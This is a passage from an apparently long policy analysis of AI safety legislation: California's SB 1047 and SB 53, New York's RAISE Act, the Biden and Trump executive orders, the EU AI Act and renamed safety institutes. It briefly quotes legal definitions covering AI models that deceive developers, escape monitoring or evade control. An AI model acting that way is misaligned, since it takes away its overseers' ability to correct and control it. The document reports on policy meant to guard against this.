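State legislatures offer better evidence of what a hostile label can do. In California, opponents tied Senate Bill (SB) 1047, a bill on AI catastrophes, to effective altruism, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a similar bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a third bill, the RAISE Act, after legislators agreed to rewrite it.

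### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 covered very few models. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to a model if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion calculations) at a cost of over $100 million. Adapting such a model counted as making a new one only if the work cost more than $10 million. A start-up that downloaded a large model and spent $1 million adapting it would therefore have had no duties as a developer. But the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that altered copies did not cause a catastrophe, which is hard to do after the public has downloaded the model.

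SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of similar gravity.

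Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that described its tests. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. It had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, get a yearly outside audit. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters had to identify customers who could train a covered model and be able to cut them off.

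SB 1047 would have made companies legally liable for harm caused by their models, as Michigan Public (2024) reported, but it gave the power to sue over safety violations to the state's attorney general, not to injured people. The largest fines applied only if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat. They were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million.

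SB 1047 passed its final votes 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia entry on the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

### Actors, unions and "delusional" think tanks

In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it, and SB 1047 had three. One was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction. Another, Economic Security California Action, campaigns on economic inequality. The third, Encode Justice, was a youth group that came out of the ethics camp. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020 to oppose a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with computerised risk scores.

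Hinton, Bengio, Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported SB 1047. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, urged Newsom to sign it, as did more than 125 Hollywood figures in an open letter in late September 2024. Newsom had signed two bills restricting digital copies of performers a week earlier, so the signers were asking for more than protection of their own likenesses.

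OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the main technology trade groups opposed SB 1047, as did Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress. Anthropic asked for changes in July, Wiener made several of them in August, and Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The bill's text had changed between July and August, but its sponsors and their ties to effective altruism had not.

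Opponents could easily connect the bill with effective altruism through the Center for AI Safety, which had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed efforts to regulate AI research on an illusion of existential risk spread by a few "delusional" think tanks. The news site Pirate Wires made the capture argument against Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, who had co-founded a company that tests AI systems and might have gained from compulsory audits. Hendrycks gave up his stake in the company.

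Some Democrats used the distraction argument instead. Representative Zoe Lofgren complained to Wiener that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected proven harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. She described the bill's subject fairly, but California's legislators were passing separate bills on deepfakes in the same session.

Ethics researchers did not act as a bloc. Encode Justice was a sponsor of the bill, but a common argument among critics of the safety camp counted against it. In March 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that safety is not a property of a model, because the same output can be harmless or dangerous depending on who uses it and for what. This is a reason to doubt a law that decides which models to regulate by how much computing was used to train them.

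### The veto

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not mention effective altruism, extinction or the bill's sponsors. Newsom agrees with Wiener that California cannot wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejects the view that "there's no problem here to solve".

He objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system handled sensitive data, made critical decisions or worked in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

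The complaint about small models suggests that the bill was too narrow, and the one about basic functions that it was too broad. A law based on how people use AI could answer both, because it could cover a small program that helps to run a power grid and leave out a large one that summarises meetings. But it would be a poor way to prevent the catastrophes that SB 1047 targeted, because the model that summarises meetings may also be able to help someone make a pathogen.

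In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi, who supported the bill, replied that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, publishing it and following it. That understates the bill, which also required audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

Newsom probably had commercial reasons as well. He began his case in the veto message by pointing out that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Twelve days before the veto, he had told a technology conference that he worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers.

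If the attacks on "doomers" influenced Newsom, the most likely sign is his contrast between SB 1047 and the more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had just signed. That contrast resembles Lofgren's letter. But a governor could prefer to address known risks without knowing about effective altruism, and the phrase also fits his demand for evidence.

### The expert report and SB 53

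On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state write better rules, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. The group's leaders were Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Berkeley computing dean Jennifer Tour Chayes, and former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, which made it hard to dismiss the group as a front for the bill's sponsors.

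The group published its final report in June 2025 and endorsed no particular bill. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis of Wiener's next bill, quotes the report at length, mostly through a letter from the bill's sponsors, who chose passages that helped their case. The experts wanted companies to disclose their safety practices and the results of pre-release tests. They also wanted whistleblower protections and incident reporting that would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. They found "growing evidence" for some severe risks, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

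SB 53 originally required none of these disclosures. When Wiener introduced it in January 2025, it only declared an intent to legislate on frontier AI. At the end of February he added protection for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster for universities and start-ups. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the first committee analysis, which lists no opponents. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in May.

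After the experts reported, Wiener added duties for developers, and the opposition returned. By September it included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The Senate approved the final text 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists 59 votes in favour in the Assembly. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

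The author and sponsors stayed the same throughout, so opponents could have called SB 53 a doomer bill in March as easily as in September. They opposed it once it put obligations on companies.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the $100 million test. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue of more than $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers, regardless of revenue, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is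 in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to large developers. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell could therefore train an enormous model, fail to report an incident and face no fine under this section. Another weakness is that each company writes its own framework, so one that promises little can comply without doing much, although it must publish a justification whenever it materially changes those promises.

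California did not change the penalty in the first months of 2026. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026) still shows only the original 2025 wording. The state's first yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due from January 2027, along with advice on whether to update the definition of a frontier model. That advice could matter because a developer that learns to build an equally capable model with less computing power could fall outside the law.

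### New York's version

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the RAISE Act. Legislators passed it in June 2025 by 119 to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate. Its Senate sponsors included a Republican, Tony Palumbo (BillTrack50, 2025). As with SB 1047, Hinton and Bengio supported the bill and technology trade groups opposed it. Jack Clark of Anthropic also criticised it, arguing that fines of millions of dollars for technical violations could endanger smaller companies.

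The most important provision the original RAISE bill shared with SB 1047 was a ban on deploying dangerous models. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the bill prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* predicted a "tsunami" of lobbying like the one before Newsom's veto of SB 1047.

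Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the replacement text on 27 March 2026. It cut the maximum fines by 90 percent and adopted California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

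| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | 100 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
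| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outcome | Vetoed | In force | Replaced | Takes effect January 2027 |

The amended law, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, follows SB 53 so closely that its opening findings praise AI for "wildfire forecasting and prevention", a phrase Wiener had already used in SB 1047. It is stricter than SB 53 in a few places. It sets a shorter deadline for incident reports, requires large developers to file a statement naming their main owners and to pay for the office that supervises them, and lets that office write further rules. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment with California because it reduced the number of different rules companies had to follow.

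New York spent 2026 preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration opened on 10 November and that companies must register by 1 January 2027. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a team to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

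### Why SB 53 became law

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 applies just as well to SB 53, so it cannot explain why he vetoed the first bill and signed the second. Both bills select models by the amount of computing used to train them, leave out small models, and ignore whether a system is used in a high-risk setting. Before Newsom signed SB 53, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, made this point in a letter opposing the bill and asked for a threshold based on capabilities and uses.

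The best explanation is that Wiener removed the most demanding duties. SB 53 has no ban on release, no compulsory shutdown capability and no yearly audit. An earlier version would have required audits from 2030, but Wiener dropped them before the final vote. The maximum fine for a first violation on a $1 billion training run fell from $100 million under SB 1047 to $1 million. According to the law's findings, major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so a company that kept its promises had fairly little new to do.

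The expert report helped SB 53, probably by shaping its text and making it easier for Newsom to accept. He had asked for rules based on evidence, and Wiener could present the bill as the advice of Newsom's own group. The report would have been less likely to save SB 1047, because the experts called mainly for disclosure, and Newsom could have cited that to reject a ban on release a second time.

Companies' positions also shifted. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, and OpenAI and Meta cautiously welcomed it afterwards. The official list of opponents names no leading AI developer, though some of the trade groups on it represent Google and Meta. This would have reassured a governor worried about driving companies away, but the shift was largely a result of the lighter bill rather than a separate reason for him to sign.

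New York's experience supports this explanation. Hochul had no expert group of her own and had not vetoed an earlier bill, but she still insisted on changes that removed the ban on release and most of the fines, two of the features that California had dropped. However, the two states are not independent tests, because Hochul could point to SB 53 as a finished model that companies had accepted, and both governors were Democrats with large technology industries to protect. By late 2025 they also shared a reason to act, since Congress had passed no law and the Trump administration wanted to stop states from passing theirs.

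### What the label can have done

Wiener and Newsom described SB 53 in milder terms than SB 1047. The title changed from "Safe and Secure Innovation" to "Transparency". SB 1047's opening findings included a warning about weapons of mass destruction, while SB 53's begin with innovation and public trust. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), which announced the signing, called the new duties "commonsense guardrails".

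SB 53 expresses the fear of losing control of AI, which opponents call doomerism, more explicitly than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. SB 53 lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a form of catastrophic risk. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. SB 1047 covered crimes by poorly supervised models and required developers to report the escape of a model's weights, but its definition of critical harm did not list evading control separately. Newsom signed SB 53 anyway, so its predecessor's association with this fear probably does not explain his veto.

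The bill still had connections to effective altruism. The Secure AI Project had replaced the political arm of the Center for AI Safety as a sponsor. Nick Beckstead, one of the project's founders, had run the grantmaking fund that Sam Bankman-Fried financed. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis lists the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, and AI for Animals among the bill's supporters. Opponents could have used these connections to link the bill to shrimp welfare and the far future.

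Support had also broadened. The same list includes the state's labour federation, the service employees' union SEIU, the iron workers, Common Sense Media and other children's advocates, privacy and technology-equity groups, the University of California, and the California Democratic Party. Such a range of supporters makes it harder to present a bill as the project of one movement, which may have protected SB 53 from the label. But the bill's lighter duties also made it easier to support, and the two effects cannot be separated using these cases alone.

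A label could still have mattered in 2024, even though the veto message didn't use one. The legislature had approved SB 1047 by wide margins, so opponents only needed to persuade Newsom. Public opposition from Pelosi, Lofgren and other Democrats made it safer for him to side with the companies, and some of those Democrats may have been more willing to speak out because they had heard that the bill came from people obsessed with science fiction. Attacks on the sponsors may also explain why the Center for AI Safety's political arm did not sponsor SB 53. Newsom's message and Wiener's published explanation of SB 53 don't confirm either effect, though private letters or interviews could. Wiener's office attributed the new duties in SB 53 to the expert report.

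None of the three bills was a strict proposal from people with no connection to effective altruism. If companies fought such a proposal just as hard, the label would look unimportant. New York may provide such a case. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Hochul raised the possibility in September 2026 of requiring a "kill switch" for AI. SB 1047 would have required one too, but this proposal would come from a governor who had insisted on weakening the RAISE Act, and opponents would find it difficult to call her a doomer.

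## Safety and fairness in one policy: the Biden order, the EU AI Act and the renamed institutes

SB 1047 and the two laws that followed it dealt with catastrophes and left discrimination to other bills. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered both, as does the European Union's AI Act. Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office. The AI Act is still law, but European lawmakers have postponed a large part of it.

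### What Biden ordered

The Biden order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), opens by listing fraud, bias, lost jobs and threats to national security as risks of the same technology. Wang, who calls AI safety a boundary object, cites the order as an example because "safety" in it ranges from civil rights to foreign companies' training runs. The order's individual sections are easier to tell apart.

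Section 4 of the order covered powerful models. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a general model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that could seriously threaten security. Such a model might help a novice make a biological weapon, automate hacking, or escape human control through deception. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to use a law on national defence production to make developers report their training plans, their protection against theft and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the department set other conditions, the duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure California later used. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The section set no pass mark for the tests, so a developer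 could release a model that had done badly in them.

The provisions on discrimination and workers mostly assigned tasks to government departments. The Labor Department had to write best practices for employers and guidance on hiring software for federal contractors. The housing department had to explain how fair-housing law applied to software that screens tenants, and the Justice Department had to report on AI in sentencing, parole and policing. A plan for automated decisions about public benefits had to include appeals to a human reviewer. The order also directed agencies to handle data lawfully and use technical tools to protect privacy. These sections relied heavily on existing law and created few new duties for AI developers.

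Different groups welcomed different parts of the Biden order. The AFL-CIO (2023) applauded the commitment to workers. In The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step* (2023), Maya Wiley, who leads the coalition of civil-rights groups, cited race and gender discrimination. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, liked the civil-rights provisions but complained that the order exempted national security systems and did too little about police use of AI.

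The safety camp had more influence on section 4. In a letter to the think tank RAND, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" drafts, particularly for section 4, and noted that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million. RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations. Cruz was hostile to the order, but RAND's chief executive had acknowledged helping with it.

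Companies disagreed about the Biden order. NetChoice, a trade group, called it a "red tape wish list", while Axios (2023) pointed out that Meta, Google and Amazon belonged both to NetChoice and to groups that welcomed the order.

Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, written from the safety camp, cites the order as proof that the two camps unite once there is a real proposal. Both camps did support the order, but supporting it required very little of them. An executive order needs only the president's signature, so the next president could revoke it alone, and RAND's researchers and the civil-rights groups never had to bargain over a text or find votes for each other's provisions.

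### The "woke AI" charge

"Woke AI" is a hostile name for AI systems that critics say put progressive ideas about race and sex ahead of accuracy. Republicans extended the complaint to the whole order. At a rally in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel it and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans (The Washington Times, 2024). In its 2024 platform, quoted by TIME, the party said that the order "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas".

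Sen. Cruz lumped the order's concerns together most openly. In his opening statement to a Senate Commerce Committee session in July 2024, he mocked a bureaucracy that would stop AI from "spreading disinformation, promoting bias, accelerating climate change" and wiping out the human race. In his letter to RAND, he referred to the government's "woke AI 'safety' standards".

The Biden order defined red-teaming to include looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", so a developer's safety report could also have covered bias. But until the government wrote its testing guidance, the order specifically required test results on biological weapons, hacking, attempts to influence events, and models that copy themselves.

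At the July session, senators separated the two subjects. Cruz proposed rescinding the entire order, but the committee blocked him by 14 votes to 12 along party lines, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024). The committee did accept his "no woke AI" amendment. According to Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024), it would have barred agencies from requiring AI policies to promote critical race theory. Transformer reports that it would also have stopped agencies from asking developers to assess whether their systems affect some groups worse than others. Democrats had the votes to reject the amendment, so at least some of them let it through. The committee then approved the amended bill, which would have made the US AI Safety Institute permanent. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft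 had endorsed the bill, but it never became law.

### Whether the charge brought down the safety rules

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The U.S. Code records the revocation as section 2(ggg) of a longer order, the 59th item on a list of Biden's policies. The length of the list suggests that party mattered more than the AI order's contents, but Biden's signature alone was not enough to put an AI order on it. Six days before leaving office, Biden had signed a second AI order to speed up the building of data centres, and it stayed in force until July.

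Trump's later policy is a better guide to what would have happened to a Biden order that covered only safety. In June 2026, worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, he signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, describes how the White House cancelled a signing ceremony in May after technology executives objected. Under an earlier draft, developers would have voluntarily given the government access to powerful models 90 days before wider release. The final order, also voluntary, reduced that to up to 30 days. It was weaker than the draft even though nobody could call it woke.

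Biden's reporting requirements would therefore probably have ended even if he had never mentioned civil rights. The "woke" charge gave Republicans a way to explain the repeal to voters who had no opinion about training thresholds. It had more influence on which of Biden's policies came back than on the repeal itself.

Three days after the repeal, Trump signed a replacement. It called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). Fortune (2025) connected the language with Elon Musk's warnings about "woke AI". The replacement also required new versions of two memoranda on the government's own use of AI. The version that followed in April 2025 kept some protection against present harms, as agencies still had to test systems that affect people's rights and offer appeals.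 But it removed the language of equity and the specific instructions on finding and reducing discrimination.

The July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), went further. It lets agencies buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and a vendor that breaks its contract may have to pay to remove its model. The order gives the example of an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. It applies only to federal purchases, but Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told senators that companies' eagerness to sell to the government gave it "a lot of leverage" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Budd, Commerce Committee Colleagues Highlight Need to Bolster U.S. leadership*).

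The July order does not restrict tests for dangerous capabilities. On the same day, the administration published its AI Action Plan, in which it recommended testing the most capable models for national security risks and told the government's standards agency to remove diversity, misinformation and climate change from its guide to AI risks. This split favored the safety camp, whose tests continued as security policy, while the administration treated the ethics camp's concerns as the problem to be solved.

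The safety camp did lose the legal duty to report. By May 2026 the government had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, but only with developers' consent. Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, quotes the president's economic adviser comparing a possible approval process to the one for new drugs. She also observes that officials now justified tests by citing immediate security threats and said less about bias or extinction.

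### How the EU AI Act held together

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT's release, as a law about how people use AI. It would ban a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and impose checks on "high-risk" ones such as hiring, lending and policing. Digital-rights groups including EDRi and Access Now pressed for more bans, especially on face recognition in public places.

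Rules for general-purpose models came later, and both camps wanted them. The Future of Life Institute argued that a law regulating uses of AI would miss the developer of a model with thousands of uses. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, Gebru and other ethics researchers also urged the EU not to exempt these models. They feared that a large developer would pass all responsibility for biased data to the small company that turned its model into a hiring tool.

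The main opposition to the EU AI Act came from companies and the governments that supported them. Transformer's article on ethics and safety reports that two-thirds of European legislators' meetings about AI in 2023 were with industry. OpenAI lobbied for a weaker text, and the French developer Mistral, which had close ties to President Macron, nearly stopped it from passing. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves.

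Under the compromise, every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including testing the models, protecting them against theft and reporting serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk if a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. The definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights, so it can cover both camps' concerns.

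| Part of the AI Act | Example | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Social scoring | February 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Tests for systemic risk | August 2025 |
| High-risk uses | Ranking job applicants | December 2027, originally August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Safety components in toys | August 2028, originally August 2027 |

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) think extinction warnings have steered European policy. They note that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning in a speech in September 2023, and that Bengio later chaired a group drafting the code of practice for general-purpose models. The speech can't explain why the EU has rules for these models, because the European Parliament had voted for such rules three months earlier. The code is better evidence for the paper's view. Developers that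 sign it must always assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of the four, although signatories are also supposed to consider other threats to fundamental rights. The experts who turned the law's broad definition of systemic risk into practical instructions gave priority to the safety camp's concerns.

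Parliament approved the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Unlike Biden's order, the act needed a coalition to pass, and its structure helped hold one together. The high-risk rules apply mainly to companies that sell or use AI for a particular purpose, and the systemic-risk rules apply to a few developers of very large models. A legislator who cared about only one set of rules could accept the other without giving up much.

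The high-risk rules have been delayed, while the duties on general-purpose models kept their original date. In July 2025 dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause. In November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on the new dates in May 2026 and added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Protections against present harms were therefore delayed in Europe as well, but the missing standards and the companies' lobbying are enough to explain the delay without appealing to a hostile label.

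### Dropping the word "safety"

The international summits changed their name before the institutes did. Britain's meeting in November 2023 was the AI Safety Summit, France's in February 2025 was the AI Action Summit, and India's in February 2026 was the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The French agenda also made more room for jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest, so the new name did not favour only accelerationists. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI.

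Three days after that summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team on criminal misuse. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said its work would not change. Both statements can be true because bias had never been a large part of the institute's testing. Its first published results, in May 2024, covered hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomous agents, and ways around models' safeguards.

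The British institute grew under its new name. It had about 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and more than 100 by the end of 2025, with a budget of roughly £66 million a year. It also started a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, the safety camp's central concern. The renaming did the safety camp little harm, but it showed ethics researchers that the institute was no longer a place for their work.

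Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

| | US AI Safety Institute | CAISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
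| Director | Elizabeth Kelly, until early 2025 | Collin Burns for days, then Chris Fall for three months | No permanent director |
| Stated mandate | Risks to security, public safety and individual rights | Security risks, standards and foreign models | Standards and innovation for "super intelligence" |
| Testing | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Published work | Tests of American models, with Britain | Tests of Chinese models, until a reported halt | A partner's chemistry benchmark |

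The first renaming removed individual rights from the institute's mandate but did not change its funding much. According to Goldman, Congress offered up to $10 million for the institute in 2024 and again in January 2026. The new name may have made the institute easier for Republicans to defend. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, complained that CAISI was underfunded, and Kratsios told Congress that it could "benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported.

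The institute's worst problems began under its second name and had little to do with the word "safety". Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job within days, and unnamed officials then said nobody had told them about his appointment. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter in which Budd, a Republican, raised reports that the institute had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported Fall's resignation in July. By then, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and the national cyber director to help run the institute, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

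The secrecy continued. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had finished its voluntary testing rules in August but had not released them. In October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described a test of chemistry risks, but the company Scale had published it. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) called the institute "tiny" and said it had stopped publishing research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) added that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Outsiders now have less chance to check the tests than they did under Biden.

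The third name follows an order Trump signed in September 2026 telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still write "AI", although Trump has called people who don't use the new term "the enemy". Other officials use the new term. On 13 November, when a telecommunications failure had grounded every flight in the country, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary whether AI might be responsible. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the secretary corrected the reporter's terminology before saying he could not rule anything out.

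## The alliance against a federal ban on state AI laws

Trump could revoke Biden's order and rename an institute by himself, but he could not cancel a California law, because overriding state law generally takes an act of Congress. In 2025 the tech right nearly got Congress to pass one, but an unusually mixed alliance helped defeat it.

### The ten-year ban

The ban, a clause in Trump's main budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Companies argued for it on the grounds that separate state laws would cause confusion and cost too much to comply with, an argument that *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) attributes to OpenAI among others. Putting the ban in a budget bill meant Republicans did not need any Democratic votes, because a budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority,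 while most bills need 60 votes.

Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the ban on state AI laws was added to the bill so quietly that opposition picked up only after the House had passed the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative from Georgia, said she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the ban. Opponents came from nearly every part of American politics and had different reasons for opposing the ban.

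| Opponents | Main worry | Attitude to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Angela Paxton, Republican state senator in Texas | Texas would lose new laws protecting children, and its legislature would not meet again for two years | Wants innovation and light regulation |
| 17 Republican governors | States would lose the power to protect their citizens | Support "American AI dominance" |
| Steve Bannon and other populists | Technology companies would have no rules for a decade | Distrust the companies and their owners |
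| Religious conservatives | Machines could take humanity's place in creation | From "accelerating responsibly" to calling AI blasphemous |
| Unions and left-wing Democrats | Lost jobs and corporate power | Divided, since some unions want data centre work |
| AI safety groups | Nobody would regulate either present harms or long-term dangers | Fear losing control of the most capable systems |

These groups agreed only on an immediate remedy, deleting the clause. They disagreed about what the problem was, who had caused it and how bad it was, so they did not share a frame in Entman's sense. The governors wanted America to dominate AI, while Joe Allen, Bannon's colleague on War Room, called building AI one of the most blasphemous things a person could do. Even critics of the AI companies disagreed about whether AI could cause human extinction. Roger McNamee, an investor who wants much tighter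 limits on the industry, told Woolf that a statistical process applied to stored data could not threaten humanity's existence.

The ban's opponents did not need a shared frame because it covered all state AI laws. It threatened a child-protection law in Texas, a bill on catastrophic risk in California and any law a union hoped to pass the next year. A narrower ban that covered only rules for frontier models would have given Paxton and the unions much less reason to oppose it.

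Ted Cruz, who strongly supported the ban, tried to save it through a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, that cut it to five years and added limited exemptions. Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, and the compromise collapsed. Blackburn's vote mattered because Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if everyone on the Democratic side voted to delete the ban, four Republicans could give them a majority. Woolf names three Republican rebels, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, and Blackburn could be the fourth. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed deleting the ban, and in the early hours of 1 July 2025 the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

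The margin exaggerates how unpopular the ban was. The vote would probably have been close a day earlier. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbied against the ban, told Woolf that everyone had realised it didn't have enough votes. After that, supporters had little to gain by going on record in its favour, and Cruz himself voted to delete it.

Hostile labels don't explain the result. The tech right could hardly dismiss 17 Republican governors as doomers, and the text of the clause gave each group its own reason to object. Party politics did help. Woolf describes an existing rift between the tech right, including Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel, and nationalist populists such as Bannon, Greene and Tucker Carlson. The two wings had already fought over visas for skilled foreign workers, and the populists were also angry with Trump about air strikes on Iran and the files on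 the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. They had reasons to want a victory over the technologists that had nothing to do with AI. (Nearly everyone Woolf quotes was on the winning side, so the article is a better guide to their motives than to those of the ban's supporters.)

### Orders, frameworks and a threat to sue

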